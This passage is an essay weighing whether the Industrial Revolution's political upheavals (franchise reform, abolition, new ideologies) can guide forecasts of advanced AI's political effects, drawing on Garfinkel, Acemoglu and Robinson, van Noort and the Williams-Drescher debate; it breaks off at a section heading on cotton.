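# The Industrial Revolution's political upheavals as a guide to AI's possible political consequences

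## What Garfinkel's comparison claims

The Industrial Revolution was the shift to machine production and fossil energy that began in Britain in the later eighteenth century. Over the next two hundred years, industrialization spread to most of the world, moving work and output from farming and handicraft into mechanized industry. Politics changed over the same period. In 1750, hardly anyone lived under a government that a large share of adults had elected, the law protected slavery throughout Europe's American colonies, and nobody called themselves a socialist. By 1950, most adults could vote in most of Western Europe and North America, almost every country had outlawed slavery, and communist parties ruled about a third of humanity.

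Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers treat this history as a rough guide to what AI could do to politics. One is Ben Garfinkel, formerly a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Garfinkel (2023) makes a modest claim about the AI now emerging and a much bolder one about AI that replaces most human labor.

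### From general purpose to revolutionary technology

The modest claim is that AI is beginning to emerge as a general purpose technology, meaning one that finds uses across much of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. Most inventions don't do all of these things. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while buyers were still adopting it. Once the market was saturated, output per hour stayed at its new, higher level, but the light bulb added nothing more to growth. Electricity added to growth for longer because people kept finding new uses for it.

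Few writers on the subject dispute that AI belongs in this class. *AI and the Economy* (2026) applies three tests (breadth of use, continuous improvement, and strong complementarity with other innovations) and concludes that AI passes all of them. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, also thinks AI probably belongs, and adds that it offers new ways of coming up with ideas, which would make it a method of invention as well as an invention.

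Garfinkel draws two lessons from earlier general purpose technologies. The first is that they typically lead to broad economic, military and political transformations. The second is that these transformations typically unfold very gradually and in a staggered fashion, because frictions slow them down. Much of the friction is organizational. As Kishtainy describes, steam power meant moving workers into factories. Electrification meant rebuilding production lines, and computers meant reshaping how firms ran their offices. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that steam, electricity and information technology all had big effects on productivity, but only after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity.

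The political effects come largely from the redistribution of wealth and power. In *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of the same handbook, Dafoe (2022) describes how a general purpose technology lets some groups and countries rise while others fall. People who expect to lose may resist, and their resistance has led to outcomes ranging from minor protective regulations to revolutions. Governments compete for the technology because national power comes to depend on it.

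The lesson about gradual change is the weaker of the two. Dafoe expects AI's political and economic effects to arrive faster than those of most earlier general purpose technologies. Kishtainy points out that the gains from information technology already came much faster than those from steam, which suggests that societies have become quicker at reorganizing around new machines. The lag of several decades seen with steam is therefore a poor forecast for AI.

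Garfinkel's bolder claim is that AI would be a revolutionary technology if it ultimately supplants human labor in most domains. He uses the term for a technology behind a change on the scale of the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, or the Industrial Revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly distinguishes changes on the scale of electricity from changes on the scale of industrialization. There is much less evidence about the larger changes. There have been a couple of dozen general purpose technologies such as electricity, though counts vary, and only two revolutions of the larger kind. The Neolithic Revolution began before writing, so nobody recorded its politics, and the Industrial Revolution is close to the only documented case of what a revolutionary technology does to government.

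### Scale, mechanism and direction

The political side of the comparison rests on changes during and after industrialization, including democratization, abolition and new ideologies. Democratization is the move to governments chosen in fair elections in which a large share of adults can vote. Abolition is the legal ending of the slave trade and, at a different date, of slavery itself. The new ideologies include socialism and communism, which put the industrial worker at the center of politics.

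Garfinkel cites them to show how far a technology's effects can reach. A forecaster in 1760 who knew that spinning machines and steam engines were coming might have predicted cheap cloth and deeper coal mines. Few would also have predicted that farm laborers would get the vote, or that a Russian state would govern in the name of factory workers. An AI forecast that covers only productivity and jobs could miss just as much.

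People can draw three conclusions from the history, and they easily move from the first to the two stronger ones. The *inference of scale* is that AI's political effects could be as large as those of industrialization. The *inference of mechanism* is that the causes at work during industrialization would also operate with AI. The *inference of direction* is that AI would push politics the same way, for example toward democracy.

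These can come apart. Dafoe accepts that the past two centuries have on balance been good for labor and for liberal institutions, but suggests that this arguably depended on both being economic and military complements to the new technology. Roughly, rulers needed workers and soldiers. Suppose that is right, and suppose AI then removes the need. The old mechanism (people gain political weight when those in power depend on them) would still be operating, only now it would take weight away. AI's effects could then match industrialization's in size and run against democracy, a possibility that Garfinkel considers in a separate essay, *Is Democracy a Fad?*

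The chapter concludes that AI of this kind would likely set off a period of unusually profound change. Of the three inferences, this conclusion requires only the one about scale, so Garfinkel can be right even if every cause that mattered in the nineteenth century is absent in the twenty-first.

Even so, the inference of scale assumes that industrialization did much to produce the political changes. If Britain would have ended the slave trade without the steam engine, then abolition is not evidence of how far a technology's effects can reach, and it has to come off the list. So even the weakest version of the comparison depends on what caused the political changes, and the first evidence to consider is when they happened.

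### What came first

The table sets British industrial milestones beside political events. The franchise is the legal right to vote, or the group that holds it.

| Year | British industry by that time | Political event |
|---|---|---|
| 1776 | Boulton and Watt install their first commercial steam engines | American colonies declare independence |
| 1789 | Cartwright has patented a power loom (1785) | French Revolution begins |
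| 1807 | Trevithick has run a steam locomotive on rails (1804) | Parliament bans the British slave trade |
| 1832 | The Liverpool and Manchester Railway has opened (1830) | First Reform Act widens the franchise, mainly to middle-class men |
| 1833 | Parliament restricts child labor in textile mills | Parliament legislates to end slavery in most of the empire |
| 1848 | A railway boom has joined up the main cities | Revolutions across continental Europe |
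| 1865 | Bessemer has patented a process for cheap steel (1856) | The United States abolishes slavery |
| 1867 | A lasting telegraph cable crosses the Atlantic (1866) | Second Reform Act adds many working men in towns |
| 1884 | Parsons builds a steam turbine to generate electricity | Third Reform Act adds many working men in the countryside |
| 1918 | Coal output has passed its peak (1913) | Nearly all men over 21, and women over 30 who meet a property test, get the vote |
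| 1928 | Parliament has authorized a national electricity grid (1926) | Women get the vote on the same terms as men |

The middle column is a little misleading, because an invention can be famous for decades before it makes much difference to a national economy. In *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (1985), Crafts argued that Britain grew considerably more slowly between the 1780s and the 1820s than earlier historians had thought when they described a surge in the last decades of the eighteenth century. He and the economic historian Knick Harley defended and restated the case in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (1992), and it has since been known as the Crafts-Harley view.

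*The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* gives Crafts's very low estimates of growth in Britain's national product per head: 0.31 percent a year from 1700 to 1760, and 0.35 percent a year from 1780 to 1801. At the second rate, product per head takes about two hundred years to double. It would have risen by less than 8 percent in total over those twenty-one years, even though Watt's engines were in use and cotton mills were being built. Estimates of the size of the economy in the middle of the nineteenth century have barely changed, so if Britain grew more slowly than historians used to believe, it must also have started out richer than they believed.

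Kishtainy, summarizing Crafts, explains that the steam-powered sectors were at first only a small fraction of the economy, so the gains from steam came only after 1830. This is why so much invention initially produced so little growth. As a hypothetical example, if the mechanized trades make up 5 percent of the economy and grow by 6 percent a year, while everything else grows by 0.5 percent, the whole economy grows by less than 0.8 percent. If the mechanized trades make up 30 percent of the economy and both rates stay the same, it grows by more than 2 percent.

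Crafts (2023), in *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution*, redid the calculation with better data and again found that productivity growth was very slow to accelerate, first peaking in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. The start of growth is now less clear, however. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, estimate that trend growth per person was zero before the 1660s and then accelerated twice, once before the Industrial Revolution and once after it, which means some of the growth was under way a century before the factories.

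All this limits the ways industrialization could have caused political change. The American and French revolutions and the act of 1807 all came before industry had done much to raise British output per head, and the two revolutions happened outside Britain. If industrialization led to the 1807 act, it must have done so through something that could work while industry was still small, such as the interests of manufacturers in a few towns, rather than through general prosperity. The Reform Acts of 1867 and 1884 are easier to attribute to industrialization, since mechanized industry had spread widely by then.

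However, a political change that followed industrialization was not necessarily caused by it. A long gap leaves room for other causes, such as the civil war behind the American date of 1865 and the world war behind the 1918 date. Causation could also run partly in the other direction, if earlier political change made Britain a good place to build factories. Theories of why elites, the small group that held political power and most wealth, agreed to extend the vote differ on which features of industrial society mattered, so they also differ on which dates would count against them.

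### How large the change was

The best-known attempt to measure the whole transformation in this debate is a personal project by Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser (2017), in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, looked for measures of human well-being with usable estimates reaching back to 1000 BCE, and settled on six:

- life expectancy at birth;
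- economic output (GDP) per person;
- the share of people not living in extreme poverty;
- energy capture, meaning the food, fuel and raw materials that people use, in kilocalories per person per day;
- war-making capacity, as a stand-in for technological power in general;
- the share of people living in a democracy, as a stand-in for political freedom.

On a chart running to the year 2000, all six lines stay nearly flat for millennia and then bend sharply upward shortly after 1800. Average life expectancy worldwide may have moved by about five years across the pre-industrial era, and afterwards it rose by about 36. World output per person, in 1990 international dollars, stayed between roughly 90 and 200 until 1800, then reached 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. No other event in recorded history bent the lines comparably, including the Black Death, which by Muehlhauser's estimate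 killed almost a tenth of the world's people.

The political line is the weakest of the six. It comes from Polity IV, a dataset that scores how democratic governments have been since 1800. In that year, 0.69 percent of people lived in a democracy. The chart shows zero for every earlier year, which Muehlhauser admits is somewhat inaccurate, though he is confident that real scores would look much the same. Polity IV also gives little weight to how many adults may vote, so a country can score well while excluding all women. Muehlhauser guesses that a curve for the right to vote would rise later and more gradually.

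The chart does not include slavery, so it has no curve for abolition to compare with the economic ones. Muehlhauser thought the share of people not enslaved might be the best measure of political freedom, but he gave up on plotting it because forms of bondage differ so much across cultures and centuries and the data do not exist.

Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution was the main reason for the bends, though he says this is quite plausibly wrong and certainly hard to prove. The chart therefore shows how much changed and roughly when, which is a good part of what the inference of scale requires, but it doesn't establish what caused the change.

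The Industrial Revolution may not even have been a break from earlier growth trends. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) mentions a very crude analysis that compares the size of the world economy with the time it took to double. In that analysis, the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the existing trend, as if growth had been speeding up all along. AI Impacts does not claim to have a considered view on this. If the analysis held up, the Industrial Revolution would be less surprising, but the change it brought would be just as large.

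### Whether anyone could have steered it

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at a 2018 effective altruism conference in London, Garfinkel argued that even if AI's effects could be this large, people who work on AI now don't necessarily have an exceptional chance to shape the future. Someone who wants to improve the long-run future needs leverage, by which he meant finding something that could go either way and whose outcome would then last, with foreseeably good or bad effects. Long-term importance may be necessary for leverage, but it is not sufficient.

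Garfinkel's example was an Englishman in 1780 who hopes to steer "this industry thing" so that people today are better off for it, in ways he could have predicted. Garfinkel said it is not clear that such a person could have done much. The dates above make the Englishman's position look even worse, because he would have been living in an economy that was barely growing, half a century before steam showed up in the national figures.

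Two years later, in an interview published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel considered what the Englishman might have attempted. The Englishman might have helped inventions spread faster, or tried to help one country industrialize before another. But England's dominance had faded considerably within two hundred years, and the institutions of the time may have been too hard for any individual, or even a large organization, to change.

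An audience member at the 2018 talk objected that AI differs in kind from a steam engine because it solves problems. Garfinkel partly agreed. He said people might hand over more and more responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back, a turning point with no obvious counterpart in 1780. He did not expect this soon, and if it took a thousand years, he was not optimistic that people working today would have much control over it. Although he was certainly not very confident about any of this, he still ranked AI safety and governance well above most other things a person could work on, partly because he estimated that fewer than a hundred people in the world were then working on them with the very long term in mind.

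## Did industrialization cause democratization?

Giving poor people the vote was expensive for the rich. Lord Elcho, a Liberal member of Parliament who fought the reform bills of the 1860s, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich", and British taxes did rise from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927. Anyone who thinks industrialization caused democratization has to explain why the rich agreed to it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elites of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote mainly because they feared a revolution.

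### Buying off a revolution

Their model has a small rich elite and a poor majority. In most years the poor are too disorganized to threaten anyone. Each year there is a probability q that this changes, perhaps because of a slump or a lost war. The poor could then overthrow the elite and take over the country's capital, minus whatever the fighting destroyed. To prevent this, the elite can either keep power and hand out money, or extend the vote, after which the poor majority sets taxes permanently.

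The elite would rather hand out money, because it can stop as soon as the danger has passed. But the poor can see that coming. A poor person's prospects, expressed as a steady yearly income, are:

- after a revolution: μAH/λ
- with the vote: Bh + (A − B)H
- with handouts only: Bh + (A − B)H − β(1 − q)(A − B)(H − h)

Here H is the average person's capital and h is a poor person's. A unit of capital produces A in the market economy or a smaller amount B in home production, which the government cannot tax. Voters therefore never set a tax rate above (A − B)/A. The poor make up a fraction λ of the population, a fraction μ of the capital survives a revolution, and β is the weight people put on next year relative to this one.

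The vote and the handouts differ in value to the poor only by the final term, the money they expect to miss in quiet years. If the threat of revolution rarely returns (q near 0), that term is large and handouts can be worth less than a revolution, in which case only the vote will prevent one. If the threat returns nearly every year, the term is close to zero because the poor can count on the money. So in this model, a working class that is always ready to revolt is less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later posted a correction to the paper, but these three expressions follow directly from the paper's assumptions.

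Industrialization enters the argument mainly through inequality. When the rich can afford to invest and the poor can't, H grows while h stays the same, so the poor have more to gain from revolting. Acemoglu and Robinson measure inequality with estimates of the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. In England and Wales it rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. They admit that income data for the period are not very reliable.

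Industrialization also shifts wealth into forms that are harder to tax or confiscate. *Landowners and Democracy* (Albertus 2017) summarizes an argument that Acemoglu and Robinson share with the political scientist Carles Boix: landowners can't move their land abroad if a new majority wants to tax or confiscate it. A mill owner can build the next mill abroad. Skills are even harder to seize, because rebels who occupy a factory can't confiscate what its engineers know. In *The Coevolution of Economic and Political Development from Monarchy to Democracy* (Huang 2012), workers gain power as the main source of wealth shifts from land to physical capital and then to education.

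Cities fit the theory less well than they seem to. Crowding makes it easier to start a revolt, but Acemoglu and Robinson suggest in a footnote that it affects how often the threat of revolt arises. In their model, a more frequent threat makes promises of handouts more believable, so elites have less need to extend the vote. Cities therefore support the theory only if they also make each revolt more rewarding or harder to put down.

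In an example with invented numbers, the elite has a yearly income of 100 and would lose all of it in a successful revolt. The example includes repression, which the 2000 model leaves out by assuming that revolutions always succeed.

| Yearly cost to the elite (invented numbers) | Before industrialization | After industrialization |
|---|---|---|
| **Concession:** taxes once the poor can vote | 40 | 30 |
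| Soldiers, police and lost work | 10 | 15 |
| Expected loss from revolt | 10 (a 10 percent chance) | 20 (a 20 percent chance) |
| **Repression:** total of the two rows above | 20 | 35 |

Before industrialization, the elite represses because repression costs it 20 and conceding the vote would cost it 40. Afterwards, repression would cost 35 and conceding costs 30, so it concedes. Conceding costs less because voters know that capital can leave, so they take less. Repression costs more because city crowds are harder to control and a skilled worker in jail produces nothing. With these numbers, neither change would have been enough by itself. If only the cost of conceding had changed, the elite would still have repressed, at a cost of 20 rather than 30. If only the cost of repression had changed, it would have repressed at a cost of 35 rather than 40. The elite could also have promised handouts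 of 30 a year, but nobody could have held it to the promise once the crowd had dispersed.

### Farm workers and the Reform Act

British politicians often talked as if they were making this calculation. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform bill in 1831, said the bill's principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Lord John Russell tried several times in the 1850s to extend the vote to better-off workers, but the Commons saw no need. After a sharp slump and the Hyde Park riots of 1866, the Commons passed a much wider reform.

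However, a minister might naturally say such things to a Parliament full of property owners whatever his real motive. Parliament also gave nothing in the 1840s to the Chartists, a mass movement of workers demanding the vote.

Speeches are weak evidence, then, and what matters is whether fear actually changed votes.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, used the Swing riots to test whether unrest increased support for democratic reform. Between the general elections of summer 1830 and spring 1831, English farm workers burned haystacks, extorted money and smashed threshing machines. In March 1831 the reform bill survived a vote in the Commons by only 302 to 301. The election that spring was effectively a referendum on reform, which the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots, counted those within 10 kilometers of each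 of the 244 English constituencies, and checked whether the Whigs did better near the riots, allowing for how well they had done there before.

Whigs and their Radical allies did better where there had been more riots nearby. Each extra riot went with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in their share of a constituency's seats. Nationally, their share rose from 42.9 percent in the 1830 election to 56.6 percent in 1831. Aidt and Franck credit the riots with about half of this increase, but they also estimate that the riots raised the share to 48.1 percent, which is less than two-fifths of the increase. The riots did not predict the 1830 result, which came before most of them, so it is less likely that they simply broke out in places that were already turning Whig.

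Aidt and Franck also produced much larger estimates, some large enough to explain the whole Whig gain. The riots had spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, a village in Kent, so Aidt and Franck used travel time from Sevenoaks to predict where riots would occur, assuming that travel time had no other effect on the election. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, reanalyzed the study and concluded that the gap between the larger and smaller estimates came from ignoring how the effect varied from place to place and with the number of riots. Saiegh rejects the claims that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill and that fear of revolution drove the Whig vote.

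Even if Aidt and Franck are right, their study offers little evidence about the effect of factories. The rioters were landless farm workers who broke machines on farms, and the act did not give them the vote. Before the act, most of the big industrial towns had no members of Parliament to elect. In *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, a separate study of the act, Aidt and Franck found only limited support for modernization theory, the view that economic development brings democracy.

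Evidence from the rest of Europe more strongly supports the view that fear of revolution caused democratization, though not the view that industrialization did. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that a revolution in one European country was associated with 75 percent higher odds of suffrage reform in its neighbors. A revolution in a neighboring country is a useful test because it can frighten an elite without any change in the elite's own economy.

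### Factory jobs and national income

In *Industrialization and Democracy* (World Politics, 2024), the political scientist Sam van Noort tests the link between industrialization and democracy directly, using new data on manufacturing employment in 145 countries from 1845 to 2015. Van Noort argues that a large manufacturing workforce makes mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Manufacturing employment was strongly correlated with democracy, even after accounting for income, equality, education and urbanization. The correlation also held with country fixed effects, which compare each country with its own past instead of with other countries.

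An earlier preprint, *Industrialization and Democracy* (2021), also reported a threshold: all the highly developed countries of the West and East Asia democratized when roughly 25 percent of their workers were in manufacturing, and virtually no other country reached that level without eventually becoming a well-functioning democracy. The abstract of the published article doesn't mention this threshold, which is the weaker claim. Because "eventually" has no time limit, any industrial dictatorship can be counted as a country that hasn't democratized yet. The obvious counterexamples are China and the Soviet Union, but according to van Noort's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Political Economy of Democratization and Democratic Backsliding*, neither reached the level of industrialization that the West, South Korea and Taiwan had before they democratized.

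The thesis also contains the best evidence that the relationship is causal. After Norway introduced hydroelectricity in 1892, districts with suitable rivers and waterfalls industrialized faster than the others. Their geography long predated the debate over the vote. Van Noort examined parliamentary votes on extending the suffrage between 1891 and 1906 and found that industrialization tended to make members more favorable to it. Norway already had an elected parliament, though, so this is evidence about widening the franchise and weaker evidence about how a dictatorship ends.

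For *Who Revolts?* (2019), Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig collected data on who took part in opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers were more likely to end in democracy, and this finding was very robust. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed.

Van Noort's estimate could be biased if political regimes also affect industrialization. *Regimes and Industrialization* (Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen 2020) uses two centuries of data and finds that autocracies tend to promote industry more than democracies do, partly because they want the military strength and can override people who object. That would put more factories in autocracies and hide a link between factories and democracy. If van Noort finds a positive link anyway, the true effect may be larger than the estimate.

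Industrialization also made countries richer, and rich countries are mostly democracies. But in *Income and Democracy*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) found that this link disappears once they add country fixed effects, which control for lasting differences between countries. In the paper's example, the United States is both richer and more democratic than Colombia, but something in the two countries' histories could explain both differences. If higher income itself caused democracy, a country should become more democratic when it grows richer than its own past would predict, and the paper found no such pattern in the postwar data. Over 500 years, changes in income and democracy do go together. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is because countries set off on different paths long ago, some toward both prosperity and democracy and others toward neither.

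Other economists dispute the result. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012), in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, found that income has significant effects, but that these differ between former colonies and other countries. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the original method was bound to find no effect, and that a small change to it reveals a strong one. The dispute matters less for van Noort's claim, which is about where people work. An oil exporter can become rich with hardly any factory workers, and Boix observes that most rich countries that remain authoritarian are oil exporters.

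### Manchester and Detroit

In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, Boix (2023) doubts that factory work in general was good for democracy, and contrasts the cotton mills of Manchester with the car plants of Detroit. The mills replaced skilled craftsmen with low-paid workers who each repeated a single task. Labor's share of British national income fell from around 60 percent in 1800 to 45 percent by 1845. Boix argues that with so many poor people and so much for them to claim, neither the old landowners nor the new industrialists would accept votes for everyone.

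Detroit's carmakers needed workers who could read instructions and repair machines, and paid higher wages to get them. The average yearly wage in the American car industry rose from $594 in 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924. As workers became better off and incomes more equal, the rich had less to fear from elections.

This is nearly the reverse of Acemoglu and Robinson's account, in which inequality leads to democracy by making revolt more attractive. In the invented example, inequality would give the elite more to lose both by conceding and by refusing, so we can't tell from the theory alone which effect is stronger. Albertus describes a study by the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels that found democratization less likely where family farms were scarce, a finding that fits Boix's account better.

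The dates are a problem for Boix's account, however. Britain gave many working men the vote in 1867 and 1884, before Detroit built cars. In England and Wales, the richest tenth still received almost half of all income in 1914 and less than 30 percent by the late 1960s, so much of the leveling came after workers could vote, and their votes may have partly caused it. The account is more convincing about why democracies last. By Boix's count, 28 countries had competitive elections and votes for all men after the First World War, but only 13 did in 1940. Democracy in Western Europe became much more secure after 1945, when workers were sharing in rapid growth.

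### Soldiers, party rivals and blunders

Governments may have extended the vote more because they needed soldiers than because they feared rebels. A state that drafts millions of men may have to offer them something in return, and the big extensions of 1918 and 1919 fit this explanation well. But Britain had no conscription when it passed the Reform Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884, and Sweden stayed out of the First World War yet still conceded full male suffrage when it ended, amid an economic crisis and worker protests. Mass armies were also partly a product of industry. Gerring and colleagues mention that Prussia's double-track railways let it assemble an army corps three to seven times faster than France could in the war of 1870.

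Party rivalry explains some of the oddities of Britain's 1867 Reform Act. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives helped defeat a Liberal reform bill in 1866, took office, and then passed a more radical one. They may have hoped that grateful workers would vote Conservative, but they lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that both parties thought reform was inevitable and were fighting over the terms. The act enlarged the electorate by 145 percent in the towns but only 45 percent in the Conservative countryside, which would be an odd choice for a party trying to win votes. Still, the rivalry probably affected how far the act went, since Disraeli had first proposed something much smaller.

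Some of the elite may also have wanted a larger electorate for their own purposes, because politicians who can no longer win by handing favors to a few voters have to offer schools and clean water. The share of English ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. But Acemoglu and Robinson predict the same thing, since poor voters would want schools too, so we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

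Rulers also made mistakes. Disraeli may have misjudged the new voters. Napoleon III lost his throne after a war with Prussia, and the collapse of the German army in 1918 brought down the Kaiser, though neither ruler had meant to create a republic. Such mistakes help to explain the timing of democratization, but rulers have always made mistakes, and before the nineteenth century those mistakes seldom led to mass elections.

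The most serious alternative explanation for Britain is reverse causation, in which political change helped cause industrialization. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who argued that Parliament's rise in the seventeenth century committed the state to low future taxes. If that encouraged people to invest, then limits on the crown helped bring about industry, and the same Parliament later widened its own electorate. The early start of British growth is consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't account for the evidence from Norway's waterfalls or for the many autocracies that industrialized without such limits.

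These explanations, including fear of revolution, do little to explain why women got the vote, a large exception since women are half of all adults. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's suffrage mostly to changing social values, arguing that suffragettes did not pose a serious threat of revolution and that votes for women did little to redistribute income from rich to poor.

### The United States and Germany

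Boix notes that before 1848, only a few American states and several Swiss cantons both let all men vote and held fairly competitive elections. Most Americans still worked on farms, so a country did not need factories to extend the vote widely. Albertus recounts that Alexis de Tocqueville thought small farms were good for American democracy, and widespread land ownership may have mattered more than the small size of the industrial workforce. How much this weakens the case for the 25 percent threshold depends on what counts as a democracy, since most American women could not vote before 1920 and most Black southerners could not before 1965.

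Germany is the opposite case. By 1900 it was a major industrial power with the largest socialist party in Europe. All men over 25 could vote for the national parliament, but the parliament could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled much of the rural vote. Industrialists and landowners governed together in a coalition known as "iron and rye". *Contingent Democrats* (2000) argues that support for democracy among capital and labor depends on factors such as how much they rely on the state and how much they fear the poor. Germany became a full democracy only in 1919, after losing the First World War.

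Acemoglu and Robinson explain the German case by arguing that workers there were so well organized that the elite's promises were believable, and Chancellor Otto von Bismarck could placate them with a welfare state. This explanation makes the theory hard to test. If moderate unrest leads to the vote and constant unrest leads to pensions, almost any outcome fits the theory unless researchers measure the threat of unrest independently of the outcome.

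Without its threshold, van Noort's claim holds up best: large numbers of industrial workers made a country more likely to become a democracy and stay one. This probably worked partly through fear of revolution, though the evidence for that is stronger for 1848 and 1918 than for Britain in 1832. Whether higher incomes were a separate cause is still disputed. Democratization can therefore stay on Garfinkel's list as a change that industrialization helped along, though it had already begun without industrialization in parts of America. But van Noort measures the share of people who work in manufacturing, not factory output, so a factory that runs without workers would add nothing to this measure.

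## Did industrialization cause abolition and new ideologies?

Abolition and democratization both gave rights to people who had none, but abolition is harder to attribute to industrialization because Britain's cotton mills spun fiber that enslaved people had grown.

The best-known attempt to link industrialization to abolition is *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) by Eric Williams, later the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago. Williams argued that profits from the slave trade and Caribbean sugar helped pay for Britain's factories, and that industrial capitalism then ended slavery. In his account, the sugar islands declined after the American War of Independence, with worn-out soil, heavy debts and a dependence on a protected British market. Manufacturers wanted free trade and had no reason to keep supporting the planters. Williams admired the abolitionists as propagandists, but thought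 that "overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation", just as it had demanded the end of the slave trade in 1807.

### A trade that still paid

Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was economically healthy when Britain abolished it. Using trade statistics that Williams had also relied on, he showed that trade between Britain and its Caribbean colonies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century, and its long decline began only well after 1807. At that time British colonies produced more than half the sugar consumed in North Atlantic countries, as the historian David Brion Davis noted in The New York Review of Books, and Jamaica exported five times as much coffee as Cuba and Rio de Janeiro combined.

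The planters did have bad years, including some in Drescher's own tables for 1796 to 1805. David Beck Ryden's *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2003) describes most recent historians as doubting the decline. Ryden has argued that a sugar glut left planters short of money just as Parliament was deciding on abolition, which may have weakened their resistance. The glut doesn't show that slavery was obsolete, since British sugar consumption rose by 80 percent between 1785 and 1805 even as sugar became more expensive.

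Williams's argument is no stronger for the abolition of slavery in 1833. The colonies were short of labor by then, but largely because Parliament had banned the slave trade in 1807. Between 1807 and 1834 the enslaved population fell by 10.8 percent in Jamaica and by 25.3 percent in the newer sugar colonies. Even so, the British colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil together until emancipation. Some of the decline that Williams thought led to abolition was probably caused by the earlier ban on the slave trade.

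Abolition was also expensive. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, and Britain spent about £12 million between 1816 and 1865 trying to stop the international slave trade. David Eltis, in a 1987 book that Davis reviewed, concluded that antislavery policy and Britain's economic interest were incompatible.

### Capitalism and conscience

Capitalism might still have changed what people thought was wrong, even if abolition lost them money. Davis had proposed one version of this in *The Problem of Slavery in the Age of Revolution* (1975). Many early abolitionists were Quaker merchants and manufacturers, at a time when employers were imposing stricter discipline on their own workers. The abolitionists were sincere, but Davis argued that condemning slavery also served their class interests by making wage labor look free by comparison.

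Thomas Haskell objected in 1985 that this relied on motives the abolitionists didn't know they had. He thought markets mattered because living by contracts taught people the habits of keeping promises to strangers and thinking about the distant consequences of their actions. His example was a stranger starving on the other side of the world. Most of us don't feel guilty for not going to help, because we have no ordinary way of doing it. If someone invented a cheap and instant way to get there, staying at home would begin to feel like letting the stranger die. In the same way, people could regret slavery for centuries and feel responsible for it only once they were used to acting at a distance.

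John Ashworth answered in 1987 that market habits can't explain who became an abolitionist, because slaveholders also relied on contracts and sold their crops overseas. He thought wage labor made the difference. As more people worked for wages, he argued, they came to value home and conscience as the parts of life that should stay outside the market. Slavery violated both, because an owner could sell a man's wife or children.

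The Netherlands is a problem for Haskell's argument because it was one of the most commercial societies in Europe, yet it never had a large antislavery movement and kept slavery in its American colonies until 1863. All three historians were also writing about capitalism, which is much older than the steam engine. England had long-distance trade and many wage laborers before it had factories, so even if one of the three is right, a Britain without machines might still have produced abolitionists.

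Some evidence linking industry itself to abolitionism comes from Manchester, whose economy depended on cotton. Drescher estimated that two-thirds of the town's eligible men signed a petition against the slave trade in December 1787. By 1833 nearly 1.5 million people across Britain were signing petitions for emancipation, and one roll, almost half a mile long, carried the names of 187,000 women. Drescher attributed the petitioning to widespread literacy and a tradition of political activism. Davis complained in The New York Review of Books that this didn't explain what had united Manchester's employers and artisans, or how the petitions changed votes in Parliament, which had ignored mass petitions against giving Catholics political rights.

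Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) traces the British abolition movement to events that could easily have gone differently. Many people in Britain disliked slavery by the 1760s, but almost none of them acted against it. During the quarrel with the American colonies, each side accused the other of hypocrisy over slavery. After Britain lost the war, opponents of the slave trade could present their cause as a way to restore the country's reputation for liberty. Quakers and Anglican evangelicals also had their own religious reasons for taking it up. Brown doubts that the movement would have developed as it did if the colonies had stayed in the empire, where their slaveholders would have been a powerful lobby.

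Emancipation in 1833 also owed a lot to a huge revolt by enslaved people in Jamaica at the end of 1831 and to the election of a new Parliament, the first after the Reform Act. If industrialization helped cause the Reform Act, it indirectly helped emancipation, but the best evidence on what caused the Reform Act concerns riots by farm workers.

### Cotton

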